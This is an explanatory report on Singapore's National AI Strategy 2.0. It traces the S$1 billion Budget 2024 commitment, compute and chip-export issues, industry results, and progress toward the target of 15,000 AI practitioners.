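# Singapore's National AI Strategy 2.0: its funding and its target of 15,000 AI practitioners

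## What the strategy set out to do

In February 2024, Singapore's government committed more than S$1 billion (Singapore dollars) over five years to artificial intelligence (AI), covering compute (the chips and machines that train and run AI models), talent and industry development. It also wants the country to have 15,000 AI Practitioners (tech workers who can build AI systems and put them into use).

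The target of 15,000 AI practitioners comes from Singapore's second National AI Strategy (NAIS 2.0). Lawrence Wong, who was then Deputy Prime Minister and finance minister and is now Prime Minister, launched the strategy on 4 December 2023, about ten weeks before the government announced funding for it.

### From projects to a system

In its first national AI strategy, Smart Nation Singapore's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2019), the government picked nine sectors and started with five National AI Projects: freight planning, municipal services, chronic disease, personalised education and border clearance. Each project was to go through an "AI deployment loop", in which officials, researchers and companies define a problem, develop and test a solution, and scale it up. In freight, port operators, depots and hauliers worked from separate systems, and many trucks earned money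 in only one direction. The government planned to explore a shared data platform, on which AI could eventually pool haulage jobs and assign them so that trucks earned money in both directions.

The results were useful but small. Smart Nation Singapore reported in 2021 that about 180 AI engineers had been trained over three years, and that officials expected a tool for detecting diabetic eye disease to screen 120,000 patients a year.

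In *National AI Strategy 2.0* (2025), an entry in a policy database run by the OECD, the intergovernmental economics organisation, Singapore's government explained why it had changed course. It said AI had become more powerful and more worrying, talent and resources were concentrated in a few companies and countries, and other small states were competing for them. The government wanted to go beyond flagship projects and take "a systems approach". This means working on what every AI project needs, such as skilled people, chips, data and rules, instead of choosing applications one at a time.

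The 2023 strategy departed less from the 2019 one than the slogan suggests. The 2019 strategy already had five "ecosystem enablers", including talent and data. *AI in the Public Service* (2025), an article in the civil service's own journal, ETHOS, describes research, talent and infrastructure as the focus of that first effort. In 2023, the enablers became the main structure of the plan.

### Goals and structure

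The two goals of NAIS 2.0 are "excellence", which means building strength in a few selected areas of AI, and "empowerment", which means equipping people, businesses and communities to use AI with confidence. The strategy covers three to five years, according to the press release *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2 to uplift Singapore's social and economic potential* (2023) from what is now the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI).

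The Singapore government's *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (2023) has three "systems" below its goals. These are divided into 10 "enablers", which are divided further into 15 numbered actions.

| System | Enabler | Actions, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Activity Drivers | Industry | 1. Bring AI Centres of Excellence to companies and explore sector-wide ones; 2. Strengthen AI start-ups |
| | Government | 3. Improve public service productivity |
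| | Research | 4. Update the national AI research plans |
| People & Communities | Talent | 5. Attract top AI Creators; 6. Boost the AI Practitioner pool to 15,000 |
| | Capabilities | 7. Intensify AI adoption by enterprises; 8. Train workers sector by sector |
| | Placemaking | 9. Establish an "iconic" AI site |
| Infrastructure & Environment | Compute | 10. Significantly increase high-performance compute |
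| | Data | 11. Build data services and privacy technologies; 12. Unlock government data for the public good |
| | Trusted Environment | 13. Keep regulation fit for purpose; 14. Raise the security baseline |
| | Leader in Thought and Action | 15. Be an international partner on AI |

The three purposes of the 2024 funding correspond most closely to Action 10 for compute, Actions 5 and 6 for talent, and Actions 1 and 2 for industry. The research action also covers chips for academics, and the adoption and training actions also involve industry and talent.

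The government judged that companies in Singapore mostly ran small AI projects at the application level. It wanted them to set up AI Centres of Excellence, teams based in Singapore that develop and deploy AI, to create new products and intellectual property as well as improve the companies' own processes. The inducements were grants, access to compute and talent, and suitable regulation. The main instrument for start-ups was the accelerator, a programme in which technology companies and venture capital firms supply capital, expertise and contacts.

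### The compute action

Under Action 10, the government undertook to "crowd in" compute, which mostly means getting other organisations to put their machines in Singapore. Officials would deepen partnerships with chipmakers and cloud providers to secure local capacity. They would also make sure that data centres housing AI chips had enough electricity and carbon budget, and plan for greener data centres in the longer term. The government would manage only "a small subset" of the graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work), for research, innovation and public-good uses that it judged to have merit.

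Part of the reason is that data centres use power, water and land, all of which are scarce in Singapore. The country also lacks scale, and Wong (2023) conceded in *Launch of Singapore's Second National AI Strategy* that it could not match the major powers in raw computing power.

Under this design, private companies would own most new capacity, and it would mostly serve industry. A large rise in Singapore's compute would therefore be weak evidence that the government had spent heavily. The action could also succeed with modest public spending. It sets no baseline, number of chips, power capacity or date, so almost any visible growth could count as a significant increase.

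### Creators, Practitioners and Users

The talent plans depend on three categories of people.

**AI Creators** are leading people from industry and academia who do new research or drive new uses of AI. Wong expected them to be few but very influential. Yi Tay, who leads a Google DeepMind team in Singapore working on the Gemini model, fits the description.

**AI Practitioners** are tech workers who can "create, implement and deploy" AI systems in organisations at scale. An example is a machine learning engineer who builds a bank's fraud-detection model.

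**AI Users** are the enterprises and general workforce that use AI products without building them. A public officer who uses an AI writing tool to draft a reply to a citizen is an AI User.

Only the Practitioners have a target, and the count could differ considerably depending on who is included. Wong described them as data and machine learning scientists and engineers, which suggests specialists. The strategy's own wording is looser. A software developer who connects a bought-in model to a company's customer records is arguably implementing and deploying AI, though few people would call that developer a machine learning scientist. The two talent actions do not list which occupations qualify.

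Wong spoke of more than tripling the pool by training more locals and welcoming foreign professionals, so people recruited from abroad also count towards the 15,000.

### What has a number, and what has a budget

Smart Nation Singapore's *Harnessing AI for the public good*, a one-page summary of the plan, lists all 15 actions. Only the practitioner action includes a figure, and the full text of the actions adds no other numerical target. Action 9 can at least be checked by whether the site opens. Most of the others use verbs like "strengthen", "intensify" and "explore".

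In its May 2026 update, the Singapore government published counts for some of the actions that had no numerical targets in 2023. It reported that over 70 leading companies had established AI Centres of Excellence and that five accelerator programmes had supported 165 start-ups. Without a target, there is no way to tell whether 70 centres is more or fewer than the planners hoped for. The count also does not separate centres that public support brought about from those that companies would have opened anyway.

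The strategy's enablers and actions include no budget. The strategy mentions "targeted grants" for industry and "central funding" for public-sector uses but gives no amounts, and Wong's launch speech gave none either. The S$1 billion was therefore a later decision, and the strategy has no breakdown of funding by action to check it against.

### Who carries it out

Responsibility for both developing and implementing the strategy lay with the Ministry of Communications and Information, according to the OECD entry. That ministry is now the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, or MDDI. Three other bodies do much of the work on skills and research:

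- The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), an agency of the ministry, runs the TechSkills Accelerator (TeSA), which trains tech workers and places them in jobs.
- AI Singapore, a national programme, runs the AI Apprenticeship Programme (AIAP), which the International Science Council (2026) describes as nine months of applied training. It also does research, and built SEA-LION, a family of language models for Southeast Asian languages.
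- The National Research Foundation funds public research, including the National AI Research and Development Plan.

In January 2026 the government updated that last plan, committing over S$1 billion to public AI research and research talent from 2025 to 2030. This commitment is separate from the one in Budget 2024, but the two are easy to confuse because the sums are similar and the periods overlap.

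### What changed in 2026

On 12 February 2026, Prime Minister Wong announced a National AI Council with himself as chair, according to Mothership's *S'pore to establish National AI Council, to be chaired by PM Wong* (2026). The Singapore government's *Harnessing AI As A Strategic Advantage* (2026) tasks this inter-ministerial committee with steering the national strategy and commissioning "AI Missions" in priority sectors. Until then, AI policy had been mainly one ministry's responsibility.

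The Missions cover four sectors: advanced manufacturing, connectivity (air, sea and land transport), finance and healthcare. Together these sectors produced around 40% of Singapore's GDP in 2025. In his Budget speech, Wong presented AI as a way to work around the country's lack of natural resources, ageing population and tight labour market (Fortune, 2026), and the Missions follow that logic. In transport, the government hopes that AI can help the airport and the port handle more traffic with little extra land or labour. In healthcare, the aims include supporting diagnosis and making better use of staff and equipment.

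The Missions partly resemble the national projects of 2019, which included freight and chronic disease, since they cover transport and healthcare. But the Missions are more ambitious. Each is meant to transform a whole sector and draw foreign AI companies to Singapore to help do it, whereas a 2019 project was meant to solve a defined problem and spread the solution.

Josephine Teo, the minister in charge of MDDI, announced an update to the whole strategy on 20 May 2026. MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026) summarises it as 10 refreshed priorities, one for each enabler. The enablers stayed the same, except that "Placemaking" became "Ecosystem Integration". In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at IBM Think on Tour Singapore*, Teo called the update a "double click" rather than a system reboot, and said officials had expected parts of the 2023 document to become outdated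 as soon as it came out.

Some of the changes are substantive. In 2023 the aim was to "significantly increase" compute. In 2026 it was to "enable sufficient access" to compute in line with sustainability goals, alongside research into AI that needs fewer resources. The 2026 aim is more cautious and even harder to measure.

The government kept the 15,000 target but widened its talent policy, describing the growing value of people who are not AI specialists as the biggest shift since 2023. It wants people who are "AI bilingual", such as accountants or lawyers who know their profession thoroughly and can also apply AI in it. They do not fit neatly into the 2023 categories, because they do more than a User but do not build systems as a Practitioner does.

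The update also gives more figures than the original. Over three years, the government plans to help 100,000 workers become AI bilingual, upskill 40,000 tech professionals, and support 10,000 enterprises in moving from trying AI to using it in their operations. These figures measure how many people and firms the programmes reach, so it would make no sense to add them to the 15,000, which is the size of a workforce.

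On 18 November 2026 Gan Kim Yong, Deputy Prime Minister and chairman of Singapore's central bank, set out three Missions for finance: fighting financial crime, widening access to financing, and making transactions by AI agents safe. Low (2026), in *Singapore unveils national AI missions for finance amid US chip restrictions*, reported that the speech followed new American rules requiring licences to export advanced chips to five countries, including Singapore, or to provide them with remote access to the chips. Gan said that the authorities were assessing the effect on companies and talking to US officials about access. Singapore's compute policy relies on drawing in other companies' hardware, so the licences could matter as much to it as anything in the country's own budget.

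## Where the S$1 billion goes

Wong announced the money in his Budget statement of 16 February 2024, which Singapore's Ministry of Finance published as *Pursuing Better Growth And Jobs*. He told Parliament he would invest "more than $1 billion over the next five years" in "AI compute, talent, and industry development". TechNode Global put S$1 billion at US$743 million at the time.

Wong added that part of the money would secure access to advanced chips, and that the government would work with leading companies to set up AI Centres of Excellence in Singapore. He did not say how much would go to either, or name a fund that would hold the money.

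He was more specific about other sums in the same speech. He put S$2 billion each into the National Productivity Fund and the Financial Sector Development Fund, and added S$3 billion to Research, Innovation and Enterprise 2025 (RIE2025), a five-year public research budget that the government launched in 2020 with S$25 billion. He named no such fund or budget for the AI commitment, so outsiders will find it harder to trace.

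### The breakdown of March 2024

The ministry gave its first figures on 1 March 2024, during the yearly debates in which Parliament examines each ministry's budget. MDDI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) initiatives launched to uplift Singapore's economic potential* (2024) has three items with a price:

- up to S$500 million to secure high-performance compute
- over S$20 million across three years to train students as AI Practitioners, through scholarships and overseas internships
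- S$7 million for an accelerated master's programme, run with local universities, to produce Singaporean AI researchers

These amounts add up to about S$527 million, which leaves roughly S$473 million of the S$1 billion with no published purpose beyond the three broad headings. The sum is approximate because the figures include both maximums ("up to") and minimums ("over").

In its release, the ministry listed these items alongside the S$1 billion but did not say outright that the S$1 billion would pay for them. An article on the website of the Economic Development Board (EDB), the agency that courts foreign investors, describes the March figures as a breakdown of the S$1 billion. That is the natural reading, since the items match the Budget's purposes and were announced two weeks after it.

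Compute accounts for about 95% of the itemised money. Industry development, one of the three purposes, has no figure. That day the ministry also announced several schemes without stated budgets, including visiting professorships for leading AI researchers, more mid-career training under TeSA, and a programme giving digitally mature firms access to expertise in generative AI. Some of the remaining S$473 million may have gone to these schemes.

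No later breakdown or spending report is known. The Singapore government described progress on every part of the strategy in its May 2026 update but did not say how much of the S$1 billion, or of the S$500 million for compute, it had spent. Parliamentary replies or the annual budget books could contain a figure. Actual spending remains unknown more than halfway through the five years, and the public record contains only a commitment of over S$1 billion and an itemised S$527 million.

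### Other sums that are easy to confuse with it

Singapore has announced several other amounts for AI, some of them nearly identical in size.

The S$1 billion figure most closely matches the January 2026 commitment under the National AI Research and Development (NAIRD) Plan. MDDI's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026) calls this "an additional investment". The money will fund fundamental research in areas such as responsible and resource-efficient AI, applied research, and the development of researchers from pre-university students to professors. The government had already put more than S$500 million into public AI research between 2019 and 2023.

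MDDI did not say what the new S$1 billion was additional to. The funding's dates, focus on public research and support from the National Research Foundation distinguish it from the Budget 2024 commitment, but it may not add to Singapore's overall research budget. The ministry described the plan as building on AI research under RIE, so the money is probably a share of RIE funding that the government has earmarked for AI.

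The government launched the S$150 million Enterprise Compute Initiative at Budget 2025. It has not specified whether the money comes from the 2024 commitment, where the programme would fit under either the compute or the industry heading. The programme works with Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Oracle to give companies based in Singapore cloud credits, AI tools and consultancy. It helps them build a first working version of a product and then put it into daily use.

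A second S$150 million came in October 2026, for a platform called Marvel-AI that uses AI and robots to discover new materials. The platform can screen and test up to 470 metal alloys a day, more than 400 times the usual number, according to *Singapore invests S$150 million in AI materials discovery platform* (Cher, 2026). The Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR) leads it as part of the AI Missions, with support from the National Research Foundation and several economic agencies. This list of supporters doesn't show which of them is paying.

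The table also includes a S$270 million grant for supercomputers, which matters for the question of what the compute money bought.

| Sum | Period | Source of funds | Purpose | Relation to the 2024 commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over S$500 million | 2019–2023 | Public research funding | Public AI research | Earlier money |
| Over S$1 billion | Five years from Budget 2024 | Government budget, no fund named | Compute, talent, industry | The commitment itself |
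| Up to S$500 million | Announced March 2024, no end date | The S$1 billion | High-performance compute | Part of it |
| S$270 million | Three years from October 2024 | National Research Foundation | Supercomputers and related skills | Probably separate |
| S$150 million (Enterprise Compute Initiative) | From Budget 2025, no end date | Unclear | Cloud credits, tools and advice for companies | Unclear |
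| Over S$1 billion (NAIRD Plan) | 2025–2030 | National Research Foundation, probably from RIE | Public AI research and researchers | Separate, but probably part of the RIE total |
| S$150 million (Marvel-AI) | Announced October 2026, no end date | Unclear | Materials discovery | Unclear |

The rows from 2024 onwards add up to S$3.07 billion, but at least S$500 million of that is counted twice, because the first S$1 billion already includes the compute money. Without that S$500 million, the total is S$2.57 billion. If the three smaller programmes also draw on the two S$1 billion commitments, it falls to S$2 billion. The published figures do not show where in that range the total lies. Adding the NAIRD Plan to the RIE budget would probably count another S$1 billion twice.

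### Who paid for the supercomputers

The most visible new public machines belong to the National Supercomputing Centre (NSCC), which serves researchers. Its ASPIRE 2A+ has 320 Nvidia H100 chips and a theoretical peak of 21.7 petaFLOPS (21.7 million billion calculations a second). Researchers have used it and the centre's ASPIRE 2A for climate modelling, a hospital group's tool for assigning codes to medical documents, and MERaLiON, a language model that processes speech in Southeast Asian languages and accents.

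The centre officially launched both machines on 25 October 2024. At the launch, Heng Swee Keat, then a Deputy Prime Minister and chairman of the National Research Foundation, announced the S$270 million (*DPM Heng Swee Keat at the Launch of The National Supercomputing Centre*). NSCC Singapore (2024) described the grant as funding for its next supercomputer, so it cannot have paid for the two machines already launched. The S$500 million is also an unlikely source, since the ministry had announced it less than eight months earlier. A more likely source is the S$200 million that the foundation gave the centre in 2019, which Borneo Bulletin's *Singapore invests millions in AI supercomputing* (2024) describes as the first of two tranches.

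The next machine, ASPIRE 2B, opened in June 2026. It has 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips and a peak of 115 petaFLOPS, more than five times that of ASPIRE 2A+. The centre expects to connect it to a quantum computer that Quantinuum is due to install in Singapore by the end of 2026. NSCC Singapore's *Singapore Launches Next Generation Supercomputer to Scale AI Scientific Discovery* (2026) attributes the machine's funding to the foundation's S$270 million.

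ASPIRE 2B is therefore poor evidence that the government has spent the S$500 million, and ASPIRE 2A+ is hardly better. The two sums are also meant for different users. The EDB article describes the S$500 million as paying for chips for the private and public sectors, whereas the ASPIRE machines are for research. Cloud credits for companies, such as those from the Enterprise Compute Initiative, would fit that description better than a supercomputer.

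### What S$500 million could buy

The government has not published a price per chip or a number of chips for the S$500 million. ASPIRE 2B allows a rough estimate.

Dividing the S$270 million grant by the machine's 1,536 chips gives about S$176,000 per chip. This is much more than a chip alone costs, because it also covers ordinary processors, memory, storage and the rest of the system. It is probably too high even for a complete system, since the grant also pays for training supercomputing specialists and developing the wider field. At S$176,000 per chip, S$500 million would buy about 2,800 chips and their supporting hardware. If ASPIRE 2B took only two-thirds of the grant, S$500 million would buy about 4,300.

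Both estimates assume that no other money went into ASPIRE 2B and that the government would pay similar prices. Newer chips cost more but are more powerful, and renting would also change the estimates. Still, the money would probably buy a few thousand chips, or two to three machines the size of ASPIRE 2B. That would matter a great deal to university researchers and start-ups, but it would be a small part of the country's total, given that AWS alone plans to invest S$23.5 billion in Singapore by 2028.

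The ministry called the S$500 million a start that would "catalyse further investments by industry", in line with the strategy's plan to encourage other organisations to add computing capacity. In its 2026 update, the government reported that access to compute had improved since the shortages of 2023 and that capacity was expanding through cloud providers, companies' own data centres and co-location facilities, where companies rent space for their machines.

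The government influences that expansion partly by limiting data centre capacity, which costs it little. Operators who want to build must apply for a share of the capacity, and officials judge their proposals on economic, technical and environmental grounds. A second round of applications was under way in May 2026. Companies might have built much of the new capacity because they received permission, with or without money from the S$500 million.

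### The American chip rule

Since November 2026, money and permission from Singapore have not always been enough to get chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the US Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, requires a US licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. The rule was released on 16 November and took effect three days later.

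The concern is Chinese access to these chips. American rules already restricted their sale to Chinese companies, but a Chinese company could rent time on them in a Southeast Asian data centre. Ng (2026) reported in *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses* that attention had centred on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm accused of buying Nvidia chips and rerouting them to China. Authorities in Singapore and the US are investigating it.

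The rule therefore also now requires data centres anywhere in the world to get a licence to receive advanced chips if they will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. The 90 days do not delay the licence requirement for shipments to Singapore, which is already in force.

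American companies are exempt from the Singapore requirement if the exporter meets certain reporting conditions. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, described the result as a two-tier system in which AWS, Microsoft and Google can keep importing chips while local and other foreign operators must apply for licences.

This affects Singapore's programmes unevenly. All four cloud partners in the Enterprise Compute Initiative are American, so their supply should be fairly secure. ASPIRE 2B was already running when the rule arrived, but a successor, or new chips for a local operator such as the telecoms company Singtel, would probably need a licence. If the government has not yet spent all of the S$500 million, the easiest way to spend the rest may now be to rent chips from American cloud companies. That would give Singaporean users access to chips faster but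 leave the country more dependent on a few foreign suppliers.

How much the rule reduces supply will depend on how readily Washington grants licences. The two governments agreed to follow up on arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). The bureau is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could still change it. It has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face further measures, including import restrictions, so Singapore's enforcement may affect how many chips it can get.

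### What happened in industry

The government has reported three main results for industry since 2023: more than 70 companies with AI Centres of Excellence, more than 350 companies in the Enterprise Compute Initiative, and a sharp rise in AI use among small firms. The case for crediting the S$1 billion is different for each result.

The centres are the most plausible use of the S$1 billion, because Wong named them in the Budget statement as something the government would pursue with the money. The known dates also fit, since a shared centre for manufacturers opened in September 2024 and the insurer Manulife opened its centre in December 2025. The shared centre has supported nearly 30 firms. One of them, Sunningdale, worked with it on an AI system to find defects, and early trials suggested savings of over S$150,000 a year per product.

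The government has not published what it spent on the centres. It counts centres opened since the strategy's launch in December 2023, so some may have opened before the Budget. Others belong to large technology companies such as Grab and Sea, which have strong commercial reasons to develop AI anyway.

The Enterprise Compute Initiative has a clearer link to public money, since companies join it to receive publicly funded support, but it is unknown whether that support comes from the S$1 billion. The programme's purpose is for companies to end up with a product in use, but the figure of 350 is also a count of companies that have joined, whether or not they reached that point.

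The adoption figures are the least connected to the funding. AI use among small and medium-sized firms rose from 4.2% in 2023 to 14.5% in 2024. Wong announced the S$1 billion in February 2024 and the ministry itemised part of it in March, so the government had less than a year to set up schemes, choose recipients and change what thousands of small firms did. The Enterprise Compute Initiative did not exist until 2025, so it cannot have contributed to the rise.

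The government itself credits other programmes, including SMEs Go Digital, which helps small firms adopt ready-made digital tools, and the Company Training Committees run by the National Trades Union Congress. The committees date from 2019 and have their own S$300 million grant.

Larger firms' use of AI rose from 44.0% to 62.5% over the same period, a gain of 18.5 percentage points compared with 10.3 for small firms. Programmes for small businesses cannot explain the larger firms' increase. A likelier cause of both increases is that generative AI tools became cheaper, better and easier to use, as they did in many countries. Public support may have helped small firms adopt them sooner, but measuring its effect would require comparing those firms with similar ones that received no support.

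Wider use of AI does not necessarily mean large economic gains, either. In its 2026 update, the government cited a global McKinsey survey and acknowledged that most businesses were still experimenting and relatively few had seen returns across the whole enterprise. Ng reported that in November 2026 Teo acknowledged a gap between how productive Singaporeans feel when they use generative AI themselves and how their workplaces use it.

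## The target of 15,000 AI practitioners

Unlike the S$1 billion, the practitioner target has at least one public progress figure. In May 2025, about 18 months after the strategy's launch, IMDA put Singapore's pool at more than 6,000 "AI professionals" (EDB, 2025), which was almost 9,000 short of the target. No later count has appeared.

### The starting point and the deadline

The 2023 strategy gives no starting figure. Officials have spoken both of tripling the pool, which implies 5,000 practitioners in 2023, and of more than tripling it, which implies fewer. *Singapore to Invest USD740M Into AI* (Mah, 2024) gives a figure of about 4,500. The pool has since reached 6,000, an increase of 1,000 from the higher starting figure or 1,500 from the lower one.

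The deadline is also a little vague. Business Today's *Singapore To Triple AI Pool, Build Iconic AI Site* applied the strategy's range of three to five years to the 15,000 target. By March 2024 the range had become five years. Petir's *Singapore plans to build an AI talent pool* (2024), an article from the ruling party, gave the target as "over the next five years", and the government's May 2026 update also used five years. Counting from the strategy's launch, the deadline is December 2028.

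### Who counts

The government has not published a method for counting practitioners, and it is unclear whether the figure of 6,000 comes from a survey, job records or an estimate. The strategy also defines practitioners loosely, so the count could change greatly depending on how the definition is applied. According to IMDA's *Singapore Digital Economy Report* (2025), Singapore had 214,000 tech professionals in 2024, and 14% of tech job postings that year asked for AI skills. If 14% of the tech workforce had such skills, that would be about 30,000 people, or twice the target. This is not an estimate of the pool, because job postings are a poor guide to what existing staff can do. But it suggests that IMDA's count of 6,000 uses a fairly narrow definition, and that the government could reach 15,000 with a looser one by counting more of the existing workforce.

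Foreign recruits also count towards the target, but no breakdown by nationality is public. The main training programmes are for locals, so without one it is impossible to tell how much of the growth came from training and how much from recruitment abroad. The International Science Council described talent shortages as still acute in early 2026 and said the country relied heavily on foreign expertise.

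### The 800 places of May 2025

On the day it gave the count, IMDA announced 800 job and training opportunities for local AI practitioners. IMDA's *Industry Leaders to Accelerate Tech Adoption including GenAI* (2025) divides them among three programmes.

| Programme | Places | Period | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeSA Company-Led Training | 400 | No end date | Locals taking AI roles at companies such as AWS, Microsoft, Oracle and Singtel |
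| AI Apprenticeship Programme (Industry) | 300 | Two years from June 2025 | Locals training for AI jobs over six months |
| Pinnacle AI Industry Programme | 100 | Three years from late 2025 | Existing practitioners learning to build and fine-tune advanced models |

The Pinnacle programme improves the skills of existing practitioners but does not add any. That leaves at most 700 new practitioners, or about 8% of the 9,000 still needed. The number would be lower if some places went unfilled or if some trainees would have become practitioners anyway.

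Company-led training has a big advantage over an ordinary course because an employer is involved from the start. SimplifyNext, an automation company, has hired close to 50 trainees through the programme and plans to take on 30 more. Its chief executive said over 90% of them now lead AI and automation projects there. But the wider programme also trains people for other tech jobs. At Visa, trainees from business and the humanities became software or cybersecurity engineers, according to IMDA's *How Upskilling Talent Powers AI Transformation* (2026), a promotional article produced with a broadcaster. Few of these engineers would count as AI practitioners under a narrow definition.

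MCI (2023), as the ministry was then called, told Parliament that TeSA had placed and trained more than 2,600 people in AI and data analytics roles since 2016. That averages around 30 people a month.

In August 2026 the government added almost 2,000 job and training opportunities. Teo (2026), in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at SCS Tech3 Forum*, said they were for fresh graduates and mid-career workers moving into AI and data, cybersecurity and software engineering. She did not say how many were in AI. If all were, they would cover a little over a fifth of the 9,000.

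### What the apprenticeships produced

The AI Apprenticeship Programme (AIAP), which AI Singapore started in 2018, is the best-documented route. Apprentices work on real projects for companies under the supervision of full-time engineers. Many are changing careers. AI Singapore said the programme's graduates had five to 15 years of experience in fields such as engineering, banking, teaching and law.

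About 300 people had graduated from the programme by September 2023. The strategy then promised to redesign it and "significantly increase" the number of apprentices trained each year. In a reply to Parliament on 24 February 2026, MDDI (2026) put the total since 2018 at over 400. If both figures are roughly right, the programme produced about 100 practitioners in 29 months, or about 40 a year, down from 50 to 60 a year before. Because the figures are rounded, the annual number could have risen modestly, but not by a large amount.

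The International Science Council, citing AI Singapore in 2024, gives a higher total of more than 600 graduates. The two totals conflict unless they count different things. The ministry's figure is probably safer to use because it is more recent and was a formal answer to Parliament. If the total were 600, the annual number would have at least doubled since 2023, so whether the promised expansion happened depends on which figure is correct.

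The ministry said that over 85% of graduates took AI engineering roles across the economy and the rest joined AI Singapore. In 2023 it had reported that 80% of participants received several job offers before they graduated, and that pay rose by an average of 25%.

Kenneth Tiong, a member of Parliament, asked how much of this success came from AI Singapore hiring its own graduates. He requested the share it hired from each of the last three years' cohorts and the share of its permanent staff who had been apprentices. MDDI (2026) referred him to the previous day's answer, which gives only the overall share of graduates hired, 15%. This shows that most graduates found work elsewhere, but not whether the share has risen or how many graduates were still in AI jobs a few years later.

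### Universities, retraining and recruitment

The training programmes are too small to supply most of the 9,000, so the target depends mainly on universities, existing tech workers and foreign recruits.

To reach 15,000 by December 2028, Singapore needs about 2,500 new AI practitioners a year. In 2020 the six local universities admitted 3,100 undergraduates to information and digital technology courses, according to an article republished by HR Asia. If all the new practitioners came from these courses, four in five students would have to go into AI jobs. Far fewer will, although many now learn some AI. At the National University of Singapore, the roughly 900 computer science students a year must take an AI module.

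Growth in the tech workforce alone would not be enough either. Singapore gained 5,700 tech professionals in 2024, and AI practitioners would need to make up about 44% of a gain that size every year. A large share of the new practitioners will therefore probably be software engineers and data analysts who already work in the country and move into AI. Training them is easier than training a teacher or a banker, but their moves are harder to count because they can be gradual.

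The government has not published how many people have made this move. MDDI (2025) reported that TeSA and the Career Conversion Programme, which helps workers change occupation, had moved more than 9,000 mid-career workers into tech roles over three years. That total includes software and cloud jobs as well as AI engineering.

Recruiting abroad can work faster than training. Adrian Goh, co-founder of the tech recruitment platform Nodeflair, told the outlet behind the HR Asia article that Singapore had a simpler work visa system than the United States and a quality of life that appealed to foreign specialists. Higher pay also helps Singapore recruit from within the region. Nodeflair put median pay for a lead software engineer at about S$6,600, compared with S$2,400 in Malaysia. That gap also gives companies a reason to hire engineers in Malaysia instead.

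### Is 15,000 within reach?

The two available data points, the 2023 base and the May 2025 count, allow a rough projection. They are about 18 months apart, and December 2028 is 43 months after the second.

| | Base of 5,000 | Base of 4,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioners added by May 2025 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Average added per month | 56 | 83 |
| Pool in December 2028 if the same number join each month | 8,400 | 9,600 |
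| Pool in December 2028 if the pool keeps growing at the same percentage rate | 9,300 | 11,900 |

Adding 9,000 people in 43 months means adding about 209 a month, two and a half to four times the earlier pace. The pool would have to grow by about 29% a year, compared with 13% to 21% before. If it kept growing at the earlier rate, the government would miss its target by at least 3,000 people.

The projection is sensitive to uncertain inputs, however. "More than 6,000" could mean 6,050 or 6,400. With a base of 4,500 and a true count of 6,400, growth at the same percentage rate would bring the pool to just under 15,000. The count is also undated. If it described the end of 2024, the pool grew faster than the table shows, and the most favourable of the four projections would pass 15,000. Adding the same number of people each month would still leave the pool at around 11,000 in either case. IMDA's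 phrase "AI professionals" may also cover top researchers, whom the strategy counts separately as Creators.

Growth may also have sped up since May 2025. The best sign of increased demand is the number of AI Centres of Excellence, which employ many practitioners. It rose from at least 26 that month to over 40 in August 2025 and over 70 in May 2026. But if the pool had kept growing by 56 to 83 people a month, it would stand at 7,000 to 7,500 in December 2026, and the country would need more than 300 new practitioners a month to reach 15,000 in the remaining two years.

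Officials have described progress only in general terms. In April, Tan Kiat How, Senior Minister of State at MDDI, spoke of "good progress" in building a pipeline of practitioners (Tan, 2026, *Speech by SMS Tan Kiat How’s Keynote Speech at Singapore Computer Society*). A month later, the government reported "good momentum" towards 15,000 in its update to the strategy. IMDA had a number in 2025, so it could presumably have produced another. The lack of a new number does not prove that progress is slow, but a government comfortably on course would have had good reason to publish one.

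### The researchers at the top

For AI Creators, the government planned a first group of five visiting professors over five years. Petir reported that each must spend at least 20% of their time on collaborations and have a local partner to anchor the work. By May 2026, a little over two years into the scheme, nine were at work.

Nine professors working the minimum commitment provide about as much time as two full-time researchers. The scheme's value therefore depends on what local researchers learn from them. Torsten Hoefler of ETH Zurich, for example, works with a hospital group, two research institutions, a university and the National Supercomputing Centre on predicting hip fractures from 3D simulations. The visiting professors bring expertise and contacts that a small country would struggle to hire full-time, but they could leave easily.

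Other schemes aim to keep researchers in Singapore longer. The National Research Foundation has awarded four AI fellowships to early-career scientists. The accelerated master's programme is to support 50 Singaporean students over three years.

### From specialists to everyone else

The government began shifting towards people who are not AI specialists before its 2026 update. Teo (2025), in *Address by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Computer Society (SCS)’s Tech3*, made the case for this shift after visiting many of the AI Centres of Excellence. Data scientists there told her they needed colleagues from other departments who understood the work. In a factory, process engineers know the detailed workflows and technicians know when a machine needs maintenance. Without that knowledge, an AI team can build a system that works but solves the wrong problem.

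Better tools strengthened the argument, because people can now build useful things without being AI engineers. Teo (2026), in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Committee of Supply Debate 2026*, described an auditor with 27 years at KPMG who created an AI agent to gather key information from company announcements. The agent works faster than she does, but she knows where it should look. Teo also announced the goal of 100,000 AI bilingual workers, starting with accountants and lawyers, with marketing and human resources to follow.

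In *More early adopters of AI needed in Singapore*, Roy Choudhury quoted Teo as saying that a workforce of about 3.5 million would need many more competent AI users than the government had first envisaged. Even 100,000 people are about 3% of that workforce, which is why Teo calls them "pathfinders" for others to follow.

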